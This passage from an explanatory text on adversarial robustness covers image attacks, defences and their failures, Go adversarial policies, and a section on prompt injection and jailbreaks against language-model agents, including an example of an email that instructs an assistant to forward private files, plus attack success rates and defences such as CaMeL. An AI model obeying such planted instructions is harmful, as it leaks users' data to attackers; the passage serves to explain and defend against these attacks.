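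This is strong evidence that some adversarial examples use predictive patterns, but not that all of them do. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) identifies a separate class, "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular network's weights. Nakkiran, whose work Ilyas and colleagues cite, constructed adversarial examples from which a new network could not learn to classify real images.

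Researchers also disagree about what the patterns are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful they are, because they were little help to networks trained by methods other than ordinary learning from labelled examples. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, the network's evidence is more familiar to people than it seems, but the network relies too heavily on details that are easy to alter.

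### The geometry of many dimensions

An image with 10,000 pixels is a point in a space of 10,000 dimensions, where distances behave differently than they do in three dimensions. *Adversarial Spheres*, by Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), studied this with artificial data. The network had to classify random points by which of two concentric spheres they lay on, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) summarises the paper as arguing that a classifier that gets even a small fraction of the inner sphere wrong will be much less robust.

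On a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions, each coordinate of a random point is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size. When $n$ is large, almost all points therefore lie close to the equator, whichever point is chosen as the pole. Suppose the errors form a cap around the pole that covers a share $\mu$ of the sphere. The edge of the cap is about $z_\mu/\sqrt{n}$ above the equator, where $z_\mu$ is the number of standard deviations that a bell curve exceeds with probability $\mu$. Half of all points lie on the cap's side of the equator, so they are within about that distance of an error.

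With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, this distance is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. On an ordinary globe of radius 1, it would be 1.37. Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million only doubles the distance, to about 0.21. A cap is also the most favourable shape, because any other error region of the same size has at least as many points close to it, by a theorem about spheres that *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) uses. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves related results for whole classes, including a version for images with pixel values between 0 and 1.

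The argument applies only if a classifier makes some errors. A program that classifies each point by whether its distance from the centre is above or below 1.15 makes none, and no change smaller than 0.15 can alter its answer. *A Spectral View* also describes a method that learns a nearly perfect and robust classifier for the spheres, which was extremely difficult with standard networks. Photographs, moreover, are not spread evenly over a sphere. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), this geometry alone is unlikely to explain adversarial examples in practice. The argument seems most useful as a warning that a classifier can have a very low error rate on random tests and still make an error close to almost every input.

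### Crowded features inside the network

A more recent explanation looks at how networks store features. A layer can represent more features than it has units if each feature is a pattern of activity over many units, and only a few features are active at once. This is *superposition*. The patterns have to overlap, so reading out one feature also picks up some of the others:

$$\text{readout of feature } j = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j)$$

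Here $a_i$ is how active feature $i$ is, and $v_i$ is its pattern, scaled to length 1. Storing the rose and the steak in the same connections had a similar drawback in the 1986 pattern associator.

In an ordinary image, few overlapping features are active together, so the interference stays small. An attacker can slightly activate many of them at once. If 50 unrelated features each have an overlap of 0.1 with "cat", raising each by 0.2 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.0 to the readout for "cat". The linear explanation uses the same arithmetic, but for pixels instead of features.

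Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition makes networks vulnerable to attack, using toy networks that had to pass 100 features through 20 units. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and vulnerability generally increased with it. Training on attacked inputs reduced both. In ResNet-18, a real image classifier, they could test only whether training for robustness reduced superposition. It appeared to, but they estimated superposition indirectly, from how well a second network could separate ResNet-18's activity into distinct features. A strong attack also raised the number of active features near the output from about 126 to 351.

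In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested networks with and without superposition on an artificial task where they could calculate the true answer after any change to the input. When the network had as many hidden units as classes, and so no superposition, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the true answer. With fewer units, attacks succeeded and closely followed the direction the theory predicted.

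They then trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. When ten classes had to share two dimensions, the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes' scores with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary, which seems right. The ordinary ResNet-18 in the first section scored zero under attack, although networks of this design typically have 512 dimensions for only ten classes. Crowding among the classes at the output is therefore an unlikely cause, unless training compresses them into far fewer dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues found that this can happen under strong penalties on large weights. Earlier layers may also be crowded.

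*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) tries to connect this account to non-robust features. Training a toy network on attacked inputs made it drop all 70 weak features and keep the 30 strong ones, which left fewer to pack together. But the experiment nearly guaranteed this result, because the attack was more than four times the highest value a weak feature could take. The theories are still compatible. The network may learn predictive but fragile patterns, superposition may make them easier to disturb, and alignment across many inputs explains why small changes are enough.

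### Why an attack on one network works on another

Adversarial examples often *transfer*, meaning an image altered to fool one network also fools others. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training digits into two halves and trained three networks, A, B and C. A and B had different sizes and learned from the same half, while C had the same design as A and learned from the other half. The table gives the share of digits each network got wrong.

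| Change to the digits | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that fools A (about 0.06 per pixel) | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same change enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest change is barely enough to make network A misclassify an input, so it often fails to cause an error in another network. Enlarging the change raised network C's error rate from 5.9% to 43%, even though A and C shared no training examples.

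Different networks also tend to give the same wrong answer. Goodfellow and colleagues altered images of digits to fool a deep network, then tested a simple linear classifier on the same images. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues think this happens because all such networks resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data.

The other accounts make similar predictions. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on their relabelled images, and the designs that learned the most from these images were also fooled most often by transferred attacks, as would be expected if the networks share non-robust features. In Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task, 5% of attacks transferred between networks when the inputs were uncorrelated, compared with 98% when strong correlations in the data forced the networks to arrange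 their features in nearly the same way.

Transfer weakens two possible protections. Keeping a network's weights secret may not help much, because an attacker can train a substitute on similar data and design the attack against that. Combining the outputs of several networks doesn't offer much safety either. When Goodfellow and colleagues designed an attack against just one network in a group of twelve, the group's combined output was still wrong on 87.9% of the altered digits.

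### Stickers on stop signs

All these attacks change the pixels directly. An attacker in the street can alter only the object, which the camera records from varying distances and angles and in varying light. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, searched for one pattern that would fool a classifier across many such views, and limited it to a few printable patches. When they put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, their classifier labeled it "speed limit 45" in every photograph from a stationary test and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car.

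Critics soon questioned whether this mattered for real cars. The classifier received a picture already cropped to the sign, whereas a car must first find the sign in the whole scene. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) had tested signs from an earlier version of the work on two standard object detectors, which recognised them as stop signs in most cases. Eykholt and colleagues responded in a second paper in 2018, for which they designed stickers to fool a detector. The detector missed the stickered stop sign in 63.5% of outdoor video frames. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) also objected that a vandal who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover it or knock it over.

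*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial cars and found that some published attacks worked every time on certain functions of certain cars, but that overall success rates were much lower than the original papers would suggest. One likely reason is that many cars keep a sign in memory after detecting it, so an attack that hides the sign has to work almost continuously. The stop sign result is therefore good evidence that adversarial inputs can still work despite printing, distance and movement, but weaker evidence that they are a common danger on the road. Gilmer and colleagues' objection is also weaker when an attacker needs the altered object to look normal to people.

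### Whether people make the same mistakes

People are not completely immune to these changes, so adversarial examples do not show that networks see in an entirely different way. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered images to fool ten networks at once, then tested whether the changes also fooled people. Participants saw each image for less than a tenth of a second and chose between two classes, such as "cat" and "dog". The changes made them choose the wrong class more often. The same patterns had less effect when turned upside down, so added noise alone does not explain the extra errors.

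The time limit matters, because people can usually correct a first impression. A 2023 study by Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues set no time limit. Participants saw two versions of a picture, each altered towards a different class, and chose which looked more like a cat, for example, even if the picture showed something else. They chose the version altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. This small bias in a forced choice is very different from mistaking a panda for a gibbon.

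Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people could predict a machine's mistakes. They used images that look like abstract patterns or static but that networks confidently classify as objects. When participants chose between the network's label and one random alternative, they picked the network's label about 74% of the time. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the results and ran further experiments. They found much weaker agreement between people and networks, which varied greatly between images and depended heavily on the alternative labels participants were given.

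People and networks therefore seem to share some sensitivity to these patterns, though far less than the strongest claims suggest. The overlap is too small for a human reviewer to anticipate most attacks.

### Superhuman programs that lose at Go

Adversarial inputs don't have to be tiny changes, and greater skill does not necessarily remove them. KataGo, a program that learned the board game Go mainly by playing against itself, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, using about a seventh of the computing that KataGo's own training had used.

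Their first opponent won on a technicality by getting KataGo to end the game too early under one set of scoring rules, and some Go players objected that this was not a real defeat. A later opponent won without relying on scoring rules. It lets KataGo build a large ring of connected stones and then slowly surrounds the ring, which KataGo treats as safe until it is too late to save. This opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and still won about 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move.

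The opponents did not play Go well in general, and amateurs could beat the first one. KataGo's strength came from positions that arise when good players face each other, and such players rarely build these rings. Its record against strong opponents is an average over those positions, so it was almost no guide to the worst case. The same opponent also won a few percent of its games against two other superhuman programs without any training against them, and a strong human player who studied the method could beat such programs consistently without a computer's help. KataGo's developers and the researchers then tried to train the weakness away, with limited success, as the next section describes.

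## Defences against adversarial inputs and how they have held up

The most direct defence against adversarial inputs is *adversarial training*, which means generating such inputs while the network is learning and training it on them. Goodfellow and colleagues tried a simple form of this in 2014. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, developed the version that most later work builds on.

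### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that give a low average loss on the training examples as they are. Mądry and colleagues look for weights that give a low average loss after every example has undergone the worst allowed change:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The set $\Delta$ contains the changes an attacker may make. For CIFAR-10, it contains every change that moves no pixel value by more than 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The maximisation is the attacker's problem and the minimisation is the developer's. Each round of training deals with them in turn:

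1. The algorithm takes a batch of training images and adds a small random change to each.
2. It applies the fast gradient sign method seven times, in moves of two brightness steps. If a move takes a pixel past the limit of 8, it returns the pixel to the limit.
3. It then holds the altered images fixed and adjusts the weights by gradient descent, so that the loss on those images falls.

The search in the second step might miss the worst change. To see how much this mattered, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The searches ended at different altered images, but with nearly the same loss. The researchers concluded that other gradient-based attacks would probably not do much better, though they could not rule out a few isolated changes that are far more harmful.

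Networks trained on large changes made in a single step learned to handle those changes but had no resistance to a stronger search that took repeated steps. Network size also mattered. Small networks that could learn to classify digits from ordinary images gave the same answer for every image when trained on adversarial ones.

The larger of two CIFAR-10 networks classified 95.2% of clean images correctly after ordinary training. With adversarial training, it classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% of images under the strongest attack. The 45.8% figure has held up well. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that retests defended image classifiers with AutoAttack and other attacks, reports 44.04% accuracy under attack for a network from the same paper.

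However, the protection may end abruptly. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and it still got 89.3% right at that limit. Adversarial training let this network withstand larger changes, but its accuracy still fell sharply just beyond the limit.

### Progress since 2017

The table shows the best robust accuracy on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 list, by the year each method appeared. All figures are for pixel changes of at most 8/255.

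| Year | Correct under attack | Correct, clean |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0% | 94.78% |
| 2017 | 44.04% | 87.14% |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% |

The 2024 network was still in first place in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks it first. So the best defence known still fails on more than a quarter of small photographs sorted into ten classes, under changes that most people would barely notice. With 100 classes, the leading network on RobustBench classifies 75.22% of clean images correctly and 42.66% under attack.

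These scores also apply to only one *threat model*, a description of what an attacker knows, wants and can change. A robust accuracy of 73.71% does not measure how well a network withstands stickers, rotations or larger changes to fewer pixels.

### Whether robustness has to cost accuracy

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that for some tasks no training method can avoid this loss.

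In their task, every example belongs to class +1 or class −1. One strong feature indicates the right class 95% of the time. There are also thousands of weak features, each a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average only slightly on the side of the right class. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and that average is 0.03. Their mean has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it is typically three standard deviations on the right side and indicates the right class 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can move the mean to around 0.03 on the wrong side, and a classifier that relies on it will then be right only 0.1% of the time.

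A classifier could use the strong feature instead, but it would have to give up some ordinary accuracy. If $p$ is the reliability of the strong feature and $\delta$ is the classifier's error rate on ordinary examples, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

This happens because the classifier can't distinguish between two kinds of input whose strong feature points to −1 while their weak features point to +1. Some are ordinary exceptions from class +1, which make up 5% of that class. Others are members of class −1 that an attacker has altered. The classifier must treat both kinds alike. If its ordinary accuracy is 99%, it can be wrong on only 1% of examples, which is at most a fifth of the exceptions. It therefore answers −1 on at most a fifth of these inputs, and gets at most 0.95 × 20% = 19% of attacked examples right. At 96% ordinary accuracy the limit is 76%, and at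 95% ordinary accuracy, accuracy under attack can also reach 95%.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that images from different classes are well separated in real collections. In CIFAR-10, even the two most similar training images from different classes differ by 0.212 of the brightness range at some pixel, while attacks usually change each pixel by at most 0.031. An attacked image of a cat therefore cannot coincide with an attacked image of a dog. Yang and colleagues proved that when classes are this far apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Roughly, this classifier compares an image with every possible image of each class and picks the class with the closest match.

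This shows that the images in these collections do not make the trade-off unavoidable. It does not show how to find a classifier that avoids it, because developers have only a limited number of images to learn from. Yang and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks did much better on their training images than on new ones, and that adding dropout narrowed the gap. They attribute the trade-off to current training methods.

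The leaderboard gives them some support. Robust accuracy and clean accuracy both rose between 2017 and 2024, which could not have happened if developers had been moving along a fixed trade-off. But Tsipras and colleagues also argued that networks get part of their ordinary accuracy from fragile patterns, even where a robust alternative exists. Ilyas and colleagues' experiment with relabelled images later supported this. A network that can't use those patterns will lose some accuracy unless it learns something better to replace them.

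How large the loss is depends on the comparison. The best defended CIFAR-10 network is only 1.1 percentage points less accurate on clean images than the ordinary network in the table, but that ordinary network is smaller and trained on far fewer images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 defended models with several kinds of undefended ones. These are the average results for three of the four tests:

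| Test | Defended models, clean accuracy | Loss against a similar network | Loss against the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.5% | 7.6 points | 12.0 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.6% | 17.5 points | 29.5 points |
| ImageNet | 73.1% | 8.5 points | 17.9 points |

The middle column is the fairer measure of how much accuracy adversarial training loses, although for about half the models Bunzel had no figure for exactly the same network and used one for a related network. The last column matters more to a buyer who could choose any model. On 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, the best ordinary model makes 50 errors (99.5% accuracy), while the best defended network makes 632. An organisation that expects few attacks may reasonably prefer the undefended model.

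### What more data and computing can achieve

The network that leads the CIFAR-10 list came from a study of how far adversarial training can go. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on up to 100 million artificial images from image generators of varying quality. They then fitted formulas that predict the loss from network size and the number and quality of the images.

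The formulas showed that earlier record holders had used networks too large for the amount of data. A network with 79 million weights beat the previous design, which had 267 million, with the same amount of training compute. Bartoldson and colleagues then trained a bigger network on a much larger set of images to reach 73.71%.

If the formulas hold, further gains will be far harder. They predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Getting close to that would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 modern GPUs, compared with a little over $10^{21}$ operations for the record network. An extrapolation over nearly nine orders of magnitude can easily be wrong, and a better training method would change the formulas, but this is still good evidence that scaling up today's training method won't solve the problem.

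The limit of 90% arises because many of the attacked images no longer show what their labels say. The record network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test images, and three members of the research team tried to classify those images themselves. Assuming people would classify all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the misclassified images invalid, and in 39% of these the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer.

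When the invalid images are left out, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. The human estimate comes from three researchers, a very small sample, and the attack targeted the network rather than them. Still, some of the network's remaining errors were on invalid images and should not count as errors. The result also suggests that the changes needed to fool a robust network are closer to changes that matter to people, such as turning a horse into something that looks like another animal.

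### A guarantee from random noise

A robust accuracy of 73.71% means only that known attacks failed on that share of the test images. *Certified robustness* is a mathematical guarantee that no disturbance within a stated limit changes the output. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) showed how to get this guarantee for a network of any size.

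Their method adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the most common class has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up has probability $p_B$, then no change of total size less than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can alter the combined answer. Total size here is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a bell curve has a share $p$ of its area.

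Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5, and the network classifies 90% of the noisy copies as "cat" and the other 10% as "dog". Then $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28, $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ is −1.28, and $R$ is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and 90% of them are classified as "cat". An attacker who alters the image moves the whole cloud. In the worst case, the boundary between "cat" and "dog" is flat and at right angles to the direction in which the attacker moves the cloud. Since 10% of the cloud lies beyond this boundary, the boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations from the cloud's centre. The standard deviation is 0.5, so the attacker has to move the centre by 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64 before half of the cloud is on the "dog" side.

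This turns tolerance of random noise, which is an average-case property, into a guarantee about the worst case. The price is that the network must recognise very noisy images. Cohen and colleagues give these results for ImageNet:

| Size of change | Correct, guaranteed | Correct, clean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

They chose the noise level separately for each row. More noise extends the guarantee but erases detail, which lowers accuracy on clean images.

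The guarantee covers only changes with a total size of up to 0.64, which is enough to alter one pixel value by 163 of the 255 brightness steps, or 1,000 values by about 5 steps each. An ordinary ImageNet input has about 150,000 values, and if an attacker alters all of them equally, the guarantee covers less than half a step per value. The change that made the network label the panda a gibbon altered every value by 0.007, which gives a total size of about 2.7, or about four times the limit. The guarantee generally doesn't cover rotations, blur or large stickers either.

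A certified answer can still be wrong. The certificate applies to the image the system receives, so if an attacker has already altered that image enough to produce a wrong answer, the system may certify that answer.

The probabilities are also estimates, because no one can run the network on every noise pattern. If the network gives the same answer on all 100,000 noisy copies of an image, we can be 99.9% confident that $p_A$ is at least 0.99993. That limits the certificate to 3.8 times the noise level, however robust the network is, and certifying one image this way takes 100,000 runs.

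Other methods can certify robustness to changes that stay within a limit on each pixel, which matches the usual attacks better. The one CIFAR-10 network listed on RobustBench with such a guarantee has a provable accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy of only 44.73% on clean images. It dates from 2020, so it is a poor guide to what is possible now.

### Defences that failed when attackers adapted

Certificates attracted researchers partly because so many uncertified defences had failed. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year. Seven of them worked mainly by making the gradient useless to an attacker, whether on purpose or not. Harmful inputs still existed, but the usual search could no longer find them. Athalye and colleagues then used *adaptive attacks*,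 which are designed with knowledge of the defence they face, to defeat six of the seven completely and the other partly. Adversarial training was among the methods that survived.

Researchers then began to test their own defences with adaptive attacks. Even so, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, defeated thirteen more published defences, most of which had already been tested in some such way. People who design a defence may not be the best at imagining how it will fail, and they have little reason to keep looking once their own attacks stop working.

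AutoAttack was meant to provide a minimum standard of testing that does not depend on the designer's effort. According to *RobustBench*, the paper behind the leaderboard, AutoAttack almost always found lower robustness than the original publications had claimed. Four defences on the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 list, published in 2019 and 2020, score between 0% and 1.35% when retested.

Even a strong standard test can be misleading if a defence happens to interfere with it. One network from 2024 had an accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would make it the best on RobustBench's list, but an attack adapted to its design lowered this to 73.10%. For another network, from 2021, accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20%. RobustBench therefore ranks networks by the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced.

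The same thing happened with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested twelve recent defences against either *jailbreaks*, in which a user gets a model to break its rules, or prompt injection (explained later in this section). Most of the defences had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

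Given this record, a low success rate for old attacks against a new defence is weak evidence that the defence works, particularly when only its inventors have tested it. The record does not prove that every new defence will fail, since adversarial training has lost only a little of its claimed accuracy in nine years.

### Attempts to repair the Go programs

Go should be one of the easier places to build a robust system. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) points out that Go programs already play far better than people on average, and that an attacker can only make legal moves. Ordinary and robust performance also don't fundamentally conflict, since a program that beats every opponent also beats normal ones. The paper's two modest goals were that the program should not make mistakes a human could easily correct, and that an opponent trained with little computing should not be able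 to beat it reliably.

The paper tested three repairs to KataGo, the program that lost to opponents who surrounded its rings of stones. The first, by KataGo's developers, added hand-made positions of this kind to its training. For the second, the researchers repeatedly trained a new opponent and then trained KataGo against it. For the third, they replaced its *convolutional* network, which analyses the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, to see whether the older design was the cause.

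Some of the repaired programs could beat the original attacker, but none withstood an opponent trained specifically against it. One such opponent won with a slight variant of the old strategy, after extra training that used 8% as much computing as the defence. Most of the successful new attacks still involved rings of stones.

KataGo had therefore learned to handle the examples it was shown without fully learning the principle behind them. Image classifiers trained on one kind of noise had similarly failed on another. The transformer result is also evidence that the weakness is not limited to one type of network.

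### Instructions hidden in what a model reads

Language models, unlike image classifiers, are vulnerable to *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, and the model follows them. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise the day's email, and one message might tell the assistant to forward private files to a stranger. The model receives both the request and the message as text, and nothing in its design strictly separates commands from information. Developers train models to ignore such instructions, but training does not guarantee that they will.

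A mistake does more damage when the model is part of an *agent*, a system that can take actions such as sending messages or making purchases. In tests the US AI Safety Institute reported in January 2025, the best existing attack on an agent using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 11% of the time, while new attacks designed for this model succeeded 81% of the time. In a separate comparison, making 25 attempts instead of one raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

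A large public competition had similar results. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.8 million attacks on 22 models. Only about 3% of them succeeded (more than 60,000), but in a benchmark built from the successful attacks, nearly all the agents broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 attempts. Larger and more capable models were not much safer.

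The number of attempts matters because an attacker can often try again at little cost. If each attempt has an independent probability $q$ of success, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% after ten attempts and 63% after 100. A model that resists 99% of attacks therefore gives little protection against a persistent attacker.

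Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports attack success rates by number of attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen without additional safeguards, about 18% of single attempts succeeded. With 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in about 79% of cases, or 57% with the safeguards on. In a coding environment, no attack succeeded. The results depended heavily on the setting, but they come from Anthropic's own tests and can't be used to judge today's best system, because newer models have since appeared.

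The results also show that attempts are not independent. If they were, an 18% chance of success per attempt would make at least one success virtually certain after 200 attempts. Some situations seem to resist every attack in the test, while others fail after a few attempts. Averaging over all situations hides this difference, as it did for damaged images.

### Limiting what an agent can do

Since no training method has yet made models reliably ignore hidden instructions, it is safer to assume that some will get through and limit the harm. In 2025, Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, wrote that an agent is open to data theft if it can read private information, reads material that strangers may have written, and can send information out. Developers can prevent the theft by removing any one of these abilities. For example, an assistant that reads email but can't send anything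 or open links can't pass private files to a stranger.

This protection does not depend on how the model behaves, but it rules out many of the tasks people want agents for. Asking the user to approve each risky action is less restrictive. However, users who see many harmless requests may start to approve them without reading.

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues built a more flexible system called CaMeL (*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025). One language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program of the steps needed. Another model reads the untrusted material and extracts details such as a date or an address, but cannot take any action. Conventional software runs the program, tracks where each detail came from, and checks every action against explicit rules.

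CaMeL fixes an agent's steps before any model reads an email, so a hidden instruction in the email can't add a step. The instruction could still supply a false address, but a rule can forbid sending private files to an address that came from an untrusted source. On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with these guarantees, compared with 84% for a system without the defence.

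A loss of seven percentage points seems small in exchange for a guarantee, but the guarantee is only as good as the rules people write. It also doesn't prevent every harm. If an attacker plants a false claim in a product review, CaMeL may repeat it in a summary without breaking any rule.

Limits of this kind work like symbolic programs. They either allow an action or block it, so a legitimate task that needs a blocked action fails. This is brittle by the definition in the first section, but a blocked payment is visible and usually easy to correct, while a payment to a thief may go unnoticed and be hard to recover.

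### Whether symbolic parts make a network more robust

CaMeL puts rules around a neural network. *Neural-symbolic* systems use both to reach the answer itself, usually with networks to recognise things and explicit rules to reason about them. Fodor and Pylyshyn's dispute with the connectionists might suggest that such a hybrid would have the strengths of both.

In *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (2021), Gürel, Qi and colleagues combined neural networks with logical rules to recognise road signs. Separate networks identified each sign's type, shape and content, and the system weighed their outputs using rules, such as that a stop sign has eight sides. Stickers that make one network misclassify a stop sign as a speed limit sign do not change its outline, so the other evidence can correct the error. The combined system withstood altered pixels,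 physical attacks and natural corruptions better than adversarial training and other defences did, and its accuracy on clean images stayed high.

The result is encouraging but narrow. Road signs were designed to follow simple rules about shape and colour, but few such rules distinguish cats from dogs. The networks that recognise shape can also be attacked. The rules help most when it is hard for an attacker to fool several networks at once in a consistent way. The history of adaptive attacks is a reason to test independently how hard this is.

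Hybrids can also learn shortcuts. Suppose a network must tell whether each of two switches is up or down. The system then applies the rule that a lamp is on if exactly one switch is up. During training, the only label is whether the lamp is on. The table shows what happens if the network learns to read both switches the wrong way round.

| True positions | Lamp | Network's reading | Lamp according to the rule |
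|---|---|---|---|
| up, up | off | down, down | off |
| up, down | on | down, up | on |
| down, up | on | up, down | on |
| down, down | off | up, up | off |

The system is right every time, even though the network misreads every switch. Training would not correct this, because the system's output contains no errors to learn from. If someone later reuses the network with a rule that sounds an alarm when both switches are up, the alarm will instead sound when both are down.

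In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Teso and colleagues (2023) study when networks learn *reasoning shortcuts*, which produce correct decisions from the wrong concepts. In one of their examples, a car must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. Since both lead to the same action, a network can confuse the two and still make every training decision correctly. If the same network then controls an ambulance that may drive through red lights in an emergency, it could drive at pedestrians.

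The readable rules and named concepts in the symbolic part of such a system can look like an explanation even when the names no longer match what the network has learned. The surest remedy is to train the network on labelled examples of the concepts, such as pictures marked "pedestrian" or "red light". Those labels cost money, and the people who supply them make mistakes.

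## Mistakes in the training data

Researchers call mistaken labels in the training data *label noise*, whether the labels come from people or from programs that collect them from the web. As the share of wrong labels grows, performance falls at a rate that depends heavily on whether the mistakes are spread across many wrong answers or concentrated on one.

### Why random errors can cancel

Suppose there are $K$ classes, and a share $p$ of the labels is wrong, spread evenly over the $K-1$ wrong classes. The true label then has a share of $1-p$, and each wrong label has $p/(K-1)$. The true label is the most common one as long as

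$$1-p > \frac{p}{K-1}, \quad\text{or}\quad p < \frac{K-1}{K}$$

With two classes, fewer than half of the labels may be wrong. With ten, the limit is 90%.

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, tested networks close to this limit. For every correctly labelled image, they added $\alpha$ images with random labels. A random label is right by luck once in $K$ times, so the shares are

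$$\text{true label: } \frac{1+\alpha/K}{1+\alpha} \qquad\quad \text{each wrong label: } \frac{\alpha/K}{1+\alpha}$$

The table shows this for ten classes. The last column gives the estimated number of labels of similar images needed for the true label to lead any given wrong label by three standard deviations.

| Random labels per correct one | True label | Each wrong label | Labels needed for a clear lead |
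|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.2% | 9.1% | about 290 |
| 50 | 11.8% | 9.8% | about 5,000 |
| 100 | 10.9% | 9.9% | about 19,000 |

In the bottom row, every 101 labels include on average 11 correct labels and 10 for each wrong class. This difference is so small that it only shows over thousands of examples.

Gradient descent can use this lead because it adds up the effects of many examples. With the usual loss for classifiers, an example pushes the score of class $k$ in proportion to $y_k - p_k$, where $p_k$ is the network's probability for that class and $y_k$ is 1 if the label is $k$ and 0 otherwise. Over many similar images, the average push is $q_k - p_k$, where $q_k$ is the share of labels that say $k$. The pushes from random labels mostly cancel, and the network's probabilities settle near the label shares. The network could then pick the true class nearly every time, but in the bottom row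 its confidence would be only 10.9%, close to what guessing would give.

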